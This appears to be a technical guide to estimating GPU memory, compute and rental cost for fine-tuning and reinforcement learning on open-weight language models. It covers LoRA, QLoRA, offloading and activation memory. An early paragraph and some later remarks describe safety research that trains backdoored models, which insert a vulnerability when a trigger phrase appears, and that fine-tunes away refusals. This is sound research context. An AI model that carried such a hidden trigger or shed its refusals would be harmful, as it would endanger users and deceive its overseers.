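# GPU memory and cost of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on open-weight models

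## What a fine-tuning run uses and what it is charged for

Fine-tuning is the further training of a machine-learning model that has already been trained. The first round of training, called pretraining, trains a large language model on trillions of words of text and costs far more than most universities or non-profits can afford. Fine-tuning then changes the model's behaviour using much less data. Anyone with the hardware can fine-tune an open-weight model, which is a model whose trained parameters are free to download. Safety researchers outside the large AI companies therefore do most of their training experiments on open-weight models.

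A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters, or weights, are the billions of numbers it uses to predict the next token from the tokens so far. Training begins with a forward pass, in which the computer runs a batch of examples through the model and calculates the loss, a single number that measures how far the output falls short of what the trainer wanted. A backward pass then calculates each parameter's gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. An optimizer, usually an algorithm named Adam, then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This whole round is called a training step, and a fine-tuning run typically consists of hundreds or thousands of them.

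Training methods differ mainly in where the loss comes from. In supervised fine-tuning, the researcher supplies example answers and trains the model to reproduce them token by token. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a judge has marked one as better, and makes that answer more probable relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader (such as a checking program or another model) scores them, and the update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Researchers call the model in training the policy and each output it produces a rollout. Generating rollouts takes time, so reinforcement learning needs its own budget.

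A safety researcher might fine-tune a model to have a known flaw, for example to write sound code unless a certain phrase appears in the prompt, and to insert a vulnerability when it does. Other teams can then check their detection methods against the known flaw. To test a defence, a team trains a model to keep refusing dangerous requests, then fine-tunes it again on harmful examples, as an attacker would, to see whether it still refuses. Sometimes researchers study the trained-in behaviour itself. They train a model on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, and measure whether harmful behaviour spreads to unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Almost all of these experiments need more than one run, because each requires at least a control model that had the same training without the harmful data.

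### Memory, arithmetic and price

Nearly all of this training happens on GPUs, chips that do many multiplications at once. The number of GPUs a run needs depends on memory. During training, the GPUs must hold the parameters, the gradients, the optimizer's records and the intermediate results of the forward pass. If these do not fit, the run crashes at the start. Allowing more time does not help, so the researcher has to add GPUs or pick a method that stores less.

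The number of arithmetic operations in a run determines how long the GPUs are busy. One GPU can complete any number of operations given enough time, so the natural unit is the GPU-hour, which is one GPU running for one hour. Ten GPUs running for an hour do roughly the same work as one GPU running for ten hours.

The cost of a run is its GPU-hours multiplied by the hourly rental price. Providers charge for every hour a customer holds a GPU, including time spent loading files or waiting for a bug fix. Memory affects the cost indirectly, because a model too large for a few GPUs forces the researcher to rent many and pay for all of them even while they are idle.

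### Counting the operations

A simple rule gives the arithmetic of a training run:

$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

The figure of 6 operations per parameter per token goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), who counted the operations in a transformer's matrix multiplications in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Almost all current language models are transformers. The forward pass takes 2 operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, explains that the backward pass must compute gradients both for the parameters and for the intermediate results, through which the error travels back to earlier layers. Each set of gradients requires about as much work as the forward pass, so the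 total is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6.

The token count is the number of tokens the run processes, including repeats. Kaplan and colleagues write it as batch size times number of steps. For supervised fine-tuning, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds up the lengths of all examples and multiplies the total by the number of epochs, or passes through the dataset. Prompts count as well as answers because the model processes both.

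The rule leaves out part of the work of attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on the tokens before it. That part grows with the length of the text. In the formula of Kaplan and colleagues the full forward cost per token is

$$2N + 2\, n_{\text{layer}}\, n_{\text{ctx}}\, d_{\text{model}}$$

where N is the number of parameters, n_layer the number of layers, n_ctx the length of the text in tokens and d_model the width of the model, meaning how many numbers represent each token inside it. Take a model of 8 billion parameters with 32 layers and a width of 4,096. With examples of 4,096 tokens the extra term adds about 7%, which nobody budgeting a run needs to worry about. At 32,768 tokens it adds 54%. For small models on long texts, then, the rule gives a floor.

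Some kinds of training need a different multiplier. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model sends each token through only a few of its many parallel sub-networks, so *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions of models on the Hugging Face platform, counts only the active parameters, those used for a given token. It also gives frozen parameters a separate coefficient when a run trains only a small part of the model. The GPT-3 breakdown suggests a coefficient of about 4 operations per parameter and token for LoRA, instead of 6. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small pair of matrices beside each weight matrix, so the backward pass can skip the parameter gradients of the frozen weights. It therefore saves only about a third of the training time, and its main benefit is saving memory.

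For reinforcement learning, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts 10 operations per parameter for each rollout token. Generating the rollouts takes one forward pass, or 2 operations. Another 2 go to a forward pass in which the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model, computes the probabilities of the same tokens, and ordinary training takes the remaining 6. This is a fair count of operations, but it underestimates the time needed, because a model generates text one token after another and a GPU working that way usually runs far below its top speed.

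Operations become hours when one divides them by the speed of the hardware:

$$\text{GPU-hours} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak operations per second} \times \text{utilization} \times 3600}$$

Utilization is the share of the GPU's peak speed that the run achieves. It never reaches 100% because the GPU spends part of its time moving data and waiting for other GPUs.

### The reference models and the reference GPU

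The worked examples use four model shapes. Three are dense models, which use every parameter for every token. They have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (8B, 70B and 405B), the sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 models. The fourth is an MoE model with 1 trillion total parameters, 32 billion of them active, about the size of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.

The reference GPU is the H100 SXM, the server version of the H100. NVIDIA lists it with 80 GB of memory, in servers of four or eight GPUs, and with a peak of 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The peak figure is marked with an asterisk, which the University of Tübingen explains in its cluster guide as "with sparsity". This means the chip reaches that speed only when half of the weights are zeros in a fixed pattern that it can skip. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such pattern, so the peak is half as high, which Lockwood's hardware notes give as 989.4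 trillion. An estimate based on the larger figure would predict half the time the run needs.

The examples assume 40% utilization, at which an H100 performs about 1.42 × 10^18 operations an hour. That is slightly generous for a first attempt, since short training examples, small batches or slow links between servers can all reduce utilization substantially. At 20%, all the times and costs in the examples would double.

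Suppose a researcher makes one pass through 10,000 training examples of 1,000 tokens each, or 10 million tokens in total, using full fine-tuning, which can change every parameter. The table shows the computation this run requires and the memory the weights alone take up at 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter. The dollar column assumes a price of $3.99 per GPU-hour.

| Model | Weights at 16 bits | H100s to hold the weights alone | Operations | H100-hours | Cost |
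|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 16 GB | 1 | 4.8 × 10^17 | 0.34 | $1.34 |
| 70B | 140 GB | 2 | 4.2 × 10^18 | 2.9 | $11.77 |
| 405B | 810 GB | 11 | 2.4 × 10^19 | 17.1 | $68.08 |
| MoE, 1T total, 32B active | 2,000 GB | 25 | 1.9 × 10^18 | 1.3 | $5.38 |

The MoE model is the clearest example of why memory and arithmetic need to be calculated separately. It needs less than half the arithmetic of the 70B model but more than twice the memory of the 405B one. Its $5.38 figure is also the least reliable in the table, because *Hugging Carbon* warns that MoE models have sizeable system overheads that a count of operations doesn't include.

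These costs are unrealistically low for the large models because they leave out the GPU time spent on setup. Training needs several times as much memory as the weights alone, so a 405B run needs dozens of GPUs. On 64 H100s, its 17 GPU-hours of arithmetic would take 16 minutes. If loading the weights and starting the software took half an hour, that would use another 32 GPU-hours and cost $128, nearly twice as much as the arithmetic. For the 8B model on one GPU, the same half hour would cost $2.

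### What a GPU-hour costs

The $3.99 is the on-demand price of an H100 at the cloud provider Together AI on 30 November 2026. On-demand customers pay by the hour and can leave at any time. Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* gives a second set of figures, as of 25 November. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory, and the B200 and B300 belong to NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation.

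| GPU, on demand, per hour | Together AI | Nebius |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.99 | $4.50 |
| H200 | $5.99 | $5.40 |
| B200 | $9.29 | $8.50 |
| B300 | $11.49 | $9.50 |

Neither provider is cheaper across the board. Both sell the same hardware for less on weaker terms. A preemptible GPU, one that the provider may take back at short notice, costs $2.00 an hour for an H100 at Together AI. At Nebius the preemptible price starts at $0.79 but floats with demand and can change every 15 minutes. For a short run that saves its progress often, this is a good bargain. Reserving in advance brings much less: Together AI asks $3.69 for an H100 on a reservation of 3 to 30 days and $3.45 for 31 to 90 days. (The same company's price of $5.49 for an H100 belongs to its service for running finished models and has no bearing on training.)

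These prices come after GPU rents fell through late 2024 and the first half of 2025, then rose again. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025), an article on the blog of the company Introl, quotes an H100 index from the data firm Silicon Data that fell from $3.06 in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025. The fall had ended by the time the article appeared in December 2025. *The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026), using a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers, puts the low point for one-year H100 contracts at $1.70 in October 2025 and the March 2026 price at $2.35, almost 40% higher. YipitData (2026) uses invoices to date the upturn at Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds to the middle of 2025.

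Rents kept rising through 2026, fastest for the newer chips. Between January and October, H100 rents rose 35%, B200 rents 120% and H200 rents 160%, according to Ornn Data figures reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. On 1 October, Nebius raised its on-demand H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). SemiAnalysis has a stake in the market it measures because it also arranges rentals and sells price data, but invoices, price lists and a separate data series also show prices rising.

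They agree much less on the price level. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74, while the median of 36 advertised on-demand prices was $3.53. The two samples differ, so the gap is not an exact measure of a discount. It probably exists partly because large customers negotiate long contracts in private. SemiAnalysis adds that providers keep their posted on-demand prices fixed for long periods and then change them all at once, often after the contract market has already shifted. A small research group renting by the day will mostly pay the posted price, if it can get the machines at all. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half of the providers it asked had none left.

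For the 70B run in the table, differences in rental price affect the cost more than a more precise calculation would. Its 2.9 GPU-hours cost $5.90 on Together AI's preemptible H100s, $8.08 at the October index price for completed rentals, and $13.27 on demand at Nebius. When budgeting for another year, it is safer to reuse the GPU-hours and look up the current price than to reuse the dollar cost.

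## Sizing memory for full fine-tuning, LoRA and QLoRA

The weights of an 8B model take up 16 GB and fit easily on one 80 GB H100, but full fine-tuning needs another 112 GB of GPU memory, so it does not fit. Choosing hardware based on the size of the downloaded file therefore leaves far too little memory for full fine-tuning.

### Sixteen bytes per trained parameter

The usual way of counting comes from Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, who were looking for ways to split training memory over many GPUs. It assumes the Adam optimizer and mixed precision, in which the GPU multiplies 16-bit numbers while the optimizer works with 32-bit ones. Each trained parameter then takes

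$$\underbrace{2}_{\text{weight}} + \underbrace{2}_{\text{gradient}} + \underbrace{4}_{\text{32-bit copy of the weight}} + \underbrace{8}_{\text{two running averages}} = 16\ \text{bytes}$$

The 32-bit copy is needed because a single update is often so small that a 16-bit number would round it away. The running averages track the recent gradients and the recent squared gradients, and Adam uses both to decide how far to move each parameter. The 32-bit copy and the two averages, together called the optimizer states, take up 12 of the 16 bytes per parameter. Rajbhandari and colleagues calculate 24 GB for GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 3 GB for the weights alone.

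Seven years later the convention is still in use, for instance in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026), but training software does not always follow it. Red Hat's *Estimate GPU memory for LLM fine-tuning with Red Hat AI* (2026) describes a package that stores weights and gradients at 32 bits by default. The total is still 16 bytes per parameter (4 for weights, 4 for gradients and 8 for optimizer states), because 32-bit weights need no second copy. Software that keeps a 16-bit working copy as well as 32-bit weights and gradients uses 18 bytes. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the 32-bit copy of the weights and counts 12. For a 70B model, 12 bytes per parameter means 840 GB and 16 means 1,120 GB, so 16 is the safer number for planning, and it helps to check which convention published figures use before comparing them.

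### What LoRA trains

A parameter that never changes needs no gradient and no optimizer states. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) therefore saves memory on every frozen weight matrix W. With A and B as the two small matrices it trains beside W, the model computes with

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If W turns d_in numbers into d_out numbers, A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns, so the product BA has the same shape as W. The rank r is usually between 8 and 256, and α is a fixed scaling constant. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, uses α = 32 in its experiments. B starts as all zeros, so at the first step the model behaves exactly like the original.

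Each matrix adds r × (d_in + d_out) trained parameters. One layer of Llama-3.1-8B has seven large matrices, four in the attention part and three in the feed-forward part. d_in + d_out is 8,192 for each of the query and output matrices, 5,120 for each of the key and value matrices, and 18,432 for each of the feed-forward matrices. These add up to 81,920 per layer. With 32 layers and a rank of 32, LoRA trains about 84 million parameters, roughly 1% of the model. The same calculation at rank 32 gives 414 million for a 70B Llama (161,792 per layer, 80 layers) and about 1.25 billion for the 405B model.

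Thinking Machines report 0.70 billion adapter parameters for the 8B model at rank 256, where this formula gives 0.67 billion. The difference probably comes from an adapter on the output layer, which turns the model's final internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. That adapter would add 34 million parameters, and including it also makes the formula match their counts for adapters on only some of the matrices.

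LoRA reduces memory much less than it reduces the number of trained parameters. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reports 10,000 times fewer trained parameters for GPT-3 but only a threefold cut in GPU memory. The GPU still has to hold the frozen weights, which take up 16 of the 17 GB that LoRA needs for an 8B model. Lowering the rank therefore saves little memory, about 1 GB when going from rank 32 to rank 8 on the 8B model.

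### QLoRA and 4-bit weights

QLoRA shrinks the frozen weights from 16 bits to about 4 and trains 16-bit adapters on top. Four bits can represent only 16 values. Pretrained weights mostly follow a bell curve around zero, so the 4-bit NormalFloat format introduced in *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) spaces its 16 values closely near zero and widely at the extremes. Each value then represents a similar share of the weights.

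The software divides each matrix into blocks of 64 weights and scales each block by its largest absolute value, which it must also store. Storing this constant in 32 bits adds 0.5 bits per weight, or more than 4 GB for a 70B model. Dettmers and colleagues therefore compress the constants too, a step they call double quantization, which reduces this overhead to 0.127 bits per weight. Each weight then takes 4.127 bits, or 0.516 bytes.

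QLoRA's third technique, the paged optimizer, handles sudden peaks in memory use. When an unusually long example fills the GPU's memory, the optimizer states move to CPU memory and return when the update needs them.

Multiplying the total parameter count by 0.516 bytes underestimates the memory needed, because QLoRA software normally converts only the matrices inside the layers. It keeps the output layer and the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, at 16 bits. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so these two tables contain about 1.05 billion parameters in the 8B model, an eighth of the total. Keeping them at 16 bits adds roughly 1.5 GB to the estimate.

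The table gives totals for rank 32, counting 16 bytes per adapter parameter. It leaves out activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, whose size depends on example length and batch size.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | QLoRA, every weight at 4 bits | QLoRA, embeddings and output layer at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 128 GB | 17 GB | 5.5 GB | 7 GB |
| 70B | 1,120 GB | 147 GB | 43 GB | 46 GB |
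| 405B | 6,480 GB | 830 GB | 229 GB | 235 GB |

Full fine-tuning of the 8B model takes two H100s, or one 141 GB H200 if the examples are short. The 70B model needs at least 14 H100s, which in practice means two eight-GPU servers, and the 405B model needs 81, or eleven servers. These counts apply when the software splits the weights, gradients and optimizer states across the GPUs. If every GPU keeps a full copy, adding more GPUs doesn't help fit the model in memory.

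With LoRA, fine-tuning an 8B model fits on a 24 GB gaming card such as the RTX 4090. A 70B model just fits on two H100s, with 13 GB to spare, and four leave more room. A 405B model fits on one server with eight H200s. With QLoRA, one H100 is enough for the 70B model and four are enough for the 405B. At $3.99 per GPU-hour, a 70B run costs about $64 an hour for full fine-tuning on 16 H100s, $16 for LoRA on four and $4 for QLoRA on one.

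### How close the count comes to real runs

Measured memory use is higher than the calculated figures, and the proportional gap is largest for small quantized models. Dettmers and colleagues found that the 4-bit weights of a 7B model took 5,048 MB, whereas calculating at 0.516 bytes per parameter gives 3.6 GB. Embeddings at 16 bits explain only about 0.4 GB of that gap, since this older Llama had a much smaller vocabulary. A PyTorch tutorial estimates 4.5 GB for a QLoRA run on a 7B model but reports about 7 GB in practice with 512-token examples and 10 GB with 1,024-token examples.

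The proportions are more accurate for full fine-tuning. Red Hat's memory profile of a 2B model shows about 5 GB of weights, 5 GB of gradients and 10 GB of optimizer states, the same 1:1:2 ratio as in the 4 + 4 + 8 count. Activations and the model's output take additional memory, and Red Hat then allows for up to 30% overhead.

Some of that overhead is free memory that the GPU can't use. As a run reserves and releases blocks of different sizes, the free space breaks up into pieces, and a large request fails if no single piece is big enough. Rajbhandari and colleagues saw runs of very large models crash this way with more than 30% of the memory still free. It is therefore reasonable to add 30% to the table's figures before counting activations. With that margin, QLoRA on a 70B model needs about 60 GB, which fits on an H100 but not on a 48 GB card.

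Smaller hardware can work if the researcher accepts a lower rank and shorter examples. Dettmers and colleagues trained a 65B model in under 48 GB. According to Willison (2024), the research group Answer.AI released software that trains a 70B model with QLoRA on two 24 GB gaming cards by splitting the model between them.

A GPU can also run out of memory while loading a model, even if it has enough for training. Red Hat warns users of its package that the GPU must first hold the unquantized model, because the conversion to 4 bits happens there. A 70B model therefore needs 140 GB to load, but less than half that afterward. Answer.AI's two cards have only 48 GB in total, so this limitation comes from particular software, not from QLoRA itself. A test load on the rented machine takes a few minutes and shows whether the model will load.

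### Why LoRA still does two thirds of the arithmetic

LoRA saves about a third of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning, as noted in the first section. Thinking Machines calculates the exact ratio for a single N × N weight matrix W. Full fine-tuning takes 3N² multiply-adds: N² for the forward pass, N² to carry the error back to earlier layers, and N² for the gradient of W.

LoRA can skip only the gradient of W. The frozen matrix still has to transmit the error, because the adapters in earlier layers depend on it. A and B add 6Nr multiply-adds for their own forward and backward passes, so the ratio is

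$$\frac{2N^2 + 6Nr}{3N^2} = \frac{2}{3} + \frac{2r}{N}$$

With N = 4,096, LoRA does 68% of the computation of full fine-tuning at rank 32 and 79% at rank 256. These figures leave out attention between tokens, which takes the same amount of computation under both methods and so makes the saving smaller on long texts. The saving also shrinks when runs discard most activations to save memory and recompute them during the backward pass, as many do. This adds a second forward pass of N² for both methods, so LoRA then does about three quarters of the computation of full fine-tuning.

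On the 10-million-token run from the first section, the 8B model costs $1.34 with full fine-tuning and about $0.91 with LoRA. The saving of about 43 cents is too small to be a reason to choose LoRA.

### Shrinking full fine-tuning

Some experiments need every parameter to change. The researcher can then make the optimizer states smaller or keep them somewhere other than the GPU.

An 8-bit version of Adam stores its two running averages in blocks with scaling constants, much as QLoRA stores weights. The averages then take about 2 bytes per parameter instead of 8, which lowers the total from 16 bytes per parameter to 10. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) includes 8-bit optimizer states in the usual low-memory toolkit, but they matter more in full fine-tuning, where they cover the whole model. For an 8B model, they bring the total to 80 GB,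 which fills one H100 and leaves no room for activations, so the run still needs an H200 or a second GPU. The conversion should add little time, since it happens once per parameter per step while the rest of the step grows with the number of tokens.

Muon, a newer optimizer, keeps one running average for most weight matrices where Adam keeps two. This lowers memory to about 12 bytes per parameter but adds some matrix multiplications to each update. GaLore compresses each gradient matrix into fewer dimensions before Adam processes it, which shrinks both averages, but it must periodically recompute the compression. All of these methods have the same minimum under the ZeRO count, because even an optimizer with no running averages would need 8 bytes per parameter, or 64 GB for an 8B model.

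Offloading reduces GPU memory use below that minimum by using the CPU's memory. In *ZeRO-Offload* (2021), the CPU stores the 32-bit weights and both running averages and performs the Adam update. According to *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation* (2026), the GPU keeps the 16-bit weights, the gradients and the activations. The weights and gradients take 4 bytes per parameter, so the 8B model needs 32 GB of GPU memory plus activations and fits on one H100. However, the GPU may sit idle while the much slower CPU finishes the update. ZeRO-Offload can hide this delay by starting the next step before the update is complete, but the GPU then works with weights one step out of date.

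Systems published in 2026 go further and keep only a few layers on the GPU at a time. *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU* (Yang and Wen, 2026) describes one that loads the next layer's weights while the GPU works on the current layer. During the backward pass, the CPU updates each layer as soon as its gradients arrive. This adds almost no time if the GPU has enough work per layer to cover the transfer and the update. When Yang and Wen trained a 14B model on an RTX 4090 with 16 examples of 1,024 tokens per batch, the GPU took 170 milliseconds for a layer's backward pass and the CPU side took 197, so the GPU had to wait. With 32 examples, the times were 340 and 220 milliseconds, and the GPU no longer had to wait.

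Yang and Wen report 90 to 95% of the speed of ordinary training. On a PC with one RTX 4090 and 256 GB of CPU memory, they could train models of up to 24B parameters without losing speed. Moving optimizer states and activations to solid-state drives raises the limit on the same PC to about 90B, but training runs up to 30 to 50% slower.

CPU memory then becomes the limit. In *SlideDP*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to several GPUs and measure 14.2 GiB of CPU memory per billion parameters, which comes to roughly 1,000 GiB for a 70B model. They fully fine-tuned a 72B model on a workstation with four RTX 4090s and 1 TiB of CPU memory. At the speed they report, training on 10 million tokens would take about five hours. On four H100s, SlideDP trained 4B and 8B models at within 1% of the speed of a standard system that keeps everything on the GPUs.

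Offloading can save money on short runs of large models. If loading and startup take half an hour, as in the first section's example, full fine-tuning of the 70B model on 10 million tokens costs about $44 on 16 H100s, of which $32 is for startup. On four H100s with offloading, it costs about $20, provided the machine has enough CPU memory and the GPUs reach the usual 40% utilization. The saving is a smaller share of the total on long runs, because the computation costs the same either way.

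The speed comparisons between these systems may be unreliable, because each team tuned its own system and also set up its competitors' software, and the hardware differed. Yuan and colleagues report that their system MegaTrain, which also streams layers, trained a 14B model 12 times as fast as ZeRO's offloading on an A100, an older NVIDIA server GPU. But when Yang and colleagues tested both on four H100s, ZeRO-Offload reached a slightly higher peak speed than MegaTrain. MegaTrain's memory figures also look doubtful. Yuan and colleagues report using 418 GB of CPU memory for a 43B model, which is less than 10 bytes per parameter, but by their own count it should need at least 12. A short trial run is a better basis for a budget than any of these ratios.

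There is better evidence that offloading doesn't change the result of training. Yang and colleagues trained the same 14B model for 200 steps with and without offloading, on the same data in the same order, and the loss never differed by more than 0.00063. As long as each step waits for the previous update, offloading only changes where the numbers are stored, which matters for a safety experiment that depends on full fine-tuning.

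### What 4-bit weights cost in speed and accuracy

QLoRA rounds every frozen weight in the layers to one of 16 values. Dettmers and colleagues conclude that this does not reduce accuracy. In their tests on standard language benchmarks, mostly with models of up to 3B parameters, QLoRA matched both 16-bit LoRA and full fine-tuning. On a 7B model, it matched them only with adapters on all the linear layers, rather than on just two of the attention matrices, as had been common.

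QLoRA's inventors reported these results in 2023, using average scores on ordinary tasks. A benchmark average would barely change if a model lost a backdoor that fires on one rare phrase. A team that builds such a model with QLoRA would do well to repeat at least one run with 16-bit weights.

Dettmers and colleagues also report no loss of speed against full fine-tuning in 16 bits. For most researchers, 16-bit LoRA is the fairer comparison. QLoRA does the same arithmetic as LoRA, but it first converts the 4-bit weights back to 16 bits before each multiplication. This conversion has no benefit on a GPU that has room for the 16-bit weights, so plain LoRA is the better choice for an 8B model on an H100. QLoRA is worth the extra work when it saves renting more GPUs, as it does at 70B.

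Merging a QLoRA adapter into 4-bit weights can also erase the training. Researchers often merge an adapter by adding (α/r)BA to W, because the merged model runs as fast as the original. With 4-bit weights, each sum must be rounded to one of 16 values. In a block whose largest weight is 0.1, those values are about 0.013 apart on average, so a weight that the adapter shifts by 0.001 rounds back to its original value. The merged model may then appear resistant to fine-tuning when rounding has erased the changes.

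Merging the adapter into the original 16-bit weights avoids the rounding but produces a different model from the one that was trained. The adapter was trained with the 4-bit weights and, according to PyTorch's tutorial, partly corrects their rounding errors, which the original weights don't have. The safest option is to keep the adapter separate and run it on the same 4-bit model. If an experiment needs a single merged file, the researcher can convert the 4-bit weights to 16 bits, add the adapter and save the result at 16 bits. The file is as large as the original model, but the merged model behaves like the trained one apart from small 16-bit rounding errors.

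## Fitting long reasoning traces and agent transcripts into memory

The memory totals for full fine-tuning, LoRA and QLoRA leave out activations, which makes little difference when examples are a few hundred tokens long. But some safety experiments train on much longer text, such as reasoning traces (a model's written working before it answers) or agent transcripts (records of a model calling tools over many turns). One of these can be tens of thousands of tokens long, and its activations can need more memory than the model itself.

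### Why LoRA barely helps

Longer text takes more memory in training because each token has its own activations, while all tokens share the same weights. When a matrix W turns an input x into Wx, the gradient of W depends on x, so the GPU has to keep x for every token until the backward pass. The number of stored inputs is therefore proportional to the number of tokens.

LoRA never computes the gradient of W, but the GPU must still keep W's input x, because the adapter beside W takes the same input and its gradient depends on x. The GPU must also keep the inputs of non-linear steps in the frozen layers, such as normalization, because it needs them to pass the error back to earlier adapters. *Out of the Memory Barrier* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that activation memory still grows in proportion to sequence length with parameter-efficient methods in general.

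### The activation formula

Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, added up everything that one transformer layer stores for the backward pass:

$$\text{bytes per layer} = s\,b\,h\left(34 + 5\,\frac{a\,s}{h}\right)$$

Here s is the sequence length in tokens, b is the number of sequences the GPU processes at once, h is the hidden size (the model's width), and a is the number of attention heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism within a layer). The attention part contributes 11 of the 34, the feed-forward part 19, and the two normalization steps 4. Most of the stored values take 2 bytes each.

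The second term comes from the attention scores. Each head compares every token with every other, which produces an s × s table, so this term grows with the square of the length. For a 32,768-token transcript on Llama-3.1-8B (h = 4,096 and a = 32), it comes to 172 GB per layer. FlashAttention, now the usual way to compute attention, removes this term by computing the table in small blocks in the GPU's on-chip memory, discarding each block after use and recomputing it in the backward pass.

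The constant 34 is for a GPT-3-style layer. Llama models save memory by having fewer key and value heads and no dropout, a training technique that requires storing masks, but their feed-forward part stores more wide intermediate results. *Untied Ulysses* (Ghadia, Abraham and colleagues, 2026) counts four of these. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same kind of sum comes to about 41 if all four are stored and 34 if the software recomputes one of them. So 34 still works as a rough estimate, but ordinary code, which stores all four, may need a fifth more memory.

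### One 32,768-token transcript

With FlashAttention, each layer of the 8B model stores about 4.6 GB for this transcript, and all 32 layers together store 146 GB. Activation checkpointing avoids storing most of this by keeping only each layer's input. During the backward pass, the GPU recomputes one layer at a time from its input, uses the results and discards them. The table shows the memory still needed, where L is the number of layers and v is the vocabulary size of 128,256.

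| Item | Formula | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs of all 32 layers | 2sbhL | 8.6 GB |
| One layer during recomputation | 34sbh | 4.6 GB |
| Output scores in 32 bits | 4sbv | 16.8 GB |
| Gradient of the output scores | 4sbv | 16.8 GB |

The output scores, or logits, take about twice as much memory as the checkpointed inputs of all 32 layers. At each position in the text, the model calculates a 4-byte score for every token in its vocabulary, which adds up to 513 KB per position.

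*Cut Your Losses in Large-Vocabulary Language Models* (Wijmans, Huval and colleagues, 2024) reports that the vocabulary scores take up 65% of training memory for Llama 3 8B and 89% for Gemma 2 2B. Korthikanti and colleagues had called this memory negligible, but their models had a vocabulary of 51,200, and they were comparing it with activations stored in full for every layer. FlashAttention and checkpointing have since shrunk those activations.

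LoRA on the 8B model takes 17 GB before activations. The layer inputs, the scores and their gradient bring the total to 59 GB. The 30% margin recommended earlier raises that to 77 GB, which just fits on an H100. Software often keeps a 16-bit copy of the scores as well, which adds 8.4 GB and would probably crash the run.

### Remedies on one GPU

Checkpointing is the first method to try because it saves the most memory. Korthikanti and colleagues found that it increased training time by 30 to 40%, close to the one-third increase that an extra forward pass should add to full fine-tuning. The relative increase is larger for LoRA, about half, because LoRA does less arithmetic. At 1,000 tokens, the stored activations for all 32 layers take only 4.5 GB, so checkpointing short examples wastes time.

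On very long texts, attention accounts for most of the recomputation, so it is worth storing the attention outputs and recomputing only the rest. Ghadia and colleagues increased speed by 23% this way at 512K tokens, using an extra 0.5 GiB of memory per GPU, in a setup that kept stored activations in CPU memory. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that recomputing attention for DeepSeek-V3 at 64K tokens saved 9 GB but reduced performance by about 16%.

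The next remedy is a fused or chunked loss calculation. The loss at each position needs only the correct token's score and one sum over all the scores, so software can calculate the scores in blocks, add each block to the sum and discard it. Wijmans and colleagues compared several versions on an A100, using 8,192 tokens and Gemma 2's 256,000-token vocabulary.

| Method | Peak memory for loss and gradient | Time |
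|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PyTorch | 28,000 MB | 208 ms |
| torch.compile | 16,000 MB | 143 ms |
| torchtune, 8 chunks | 9,631 MB | 169 ms |
| Liger Kernel | 1,474 MB | 304 ms |
| Cut Cross-Entropy (their own) | 1,164 MB | 145 ms |

Liger Kernel, an open-source package (Hsu, Dai and colleagues, 2024), is the slowest method here, but the extra tenth of a second hardly matters when a training step takes seconds. With either of the last two methods, the 32,768-token LoRA run needs about 30 GB, or 39 GB with the margin, so it fits on a 48 GB card.

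Cut Cross-Entropy gets some of its speed by skipping gradients too small to register in 16-bit arithmetic. In fine-tuning tests on four models, Wijmans and colleagues could not distinguish its loss curves from those of torch.compile. In pretraining, the shortcut hurt results because tokens rare or absent in the data received no gradient in the output layer. A slower variant fixed this problem, and a full fine-tuning experiment about a rare trigger word might use it as a precaution. The problem doesn't occur with LoRA when the output layer is frozen.

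Wijmans and colleagues also suggest skipping the scores for tokens that don't count towards the loss. Supervised fine-tuning usually excludes prompts from the loss, and agent training often excludes tool output, but the software they knew of still calculated scores for these tokens and then set their loss to zero. If tool output makes up three quarters of a transcript, skipping it reduces the memory needed for scores from 16.8 GB to 4.2 GB.

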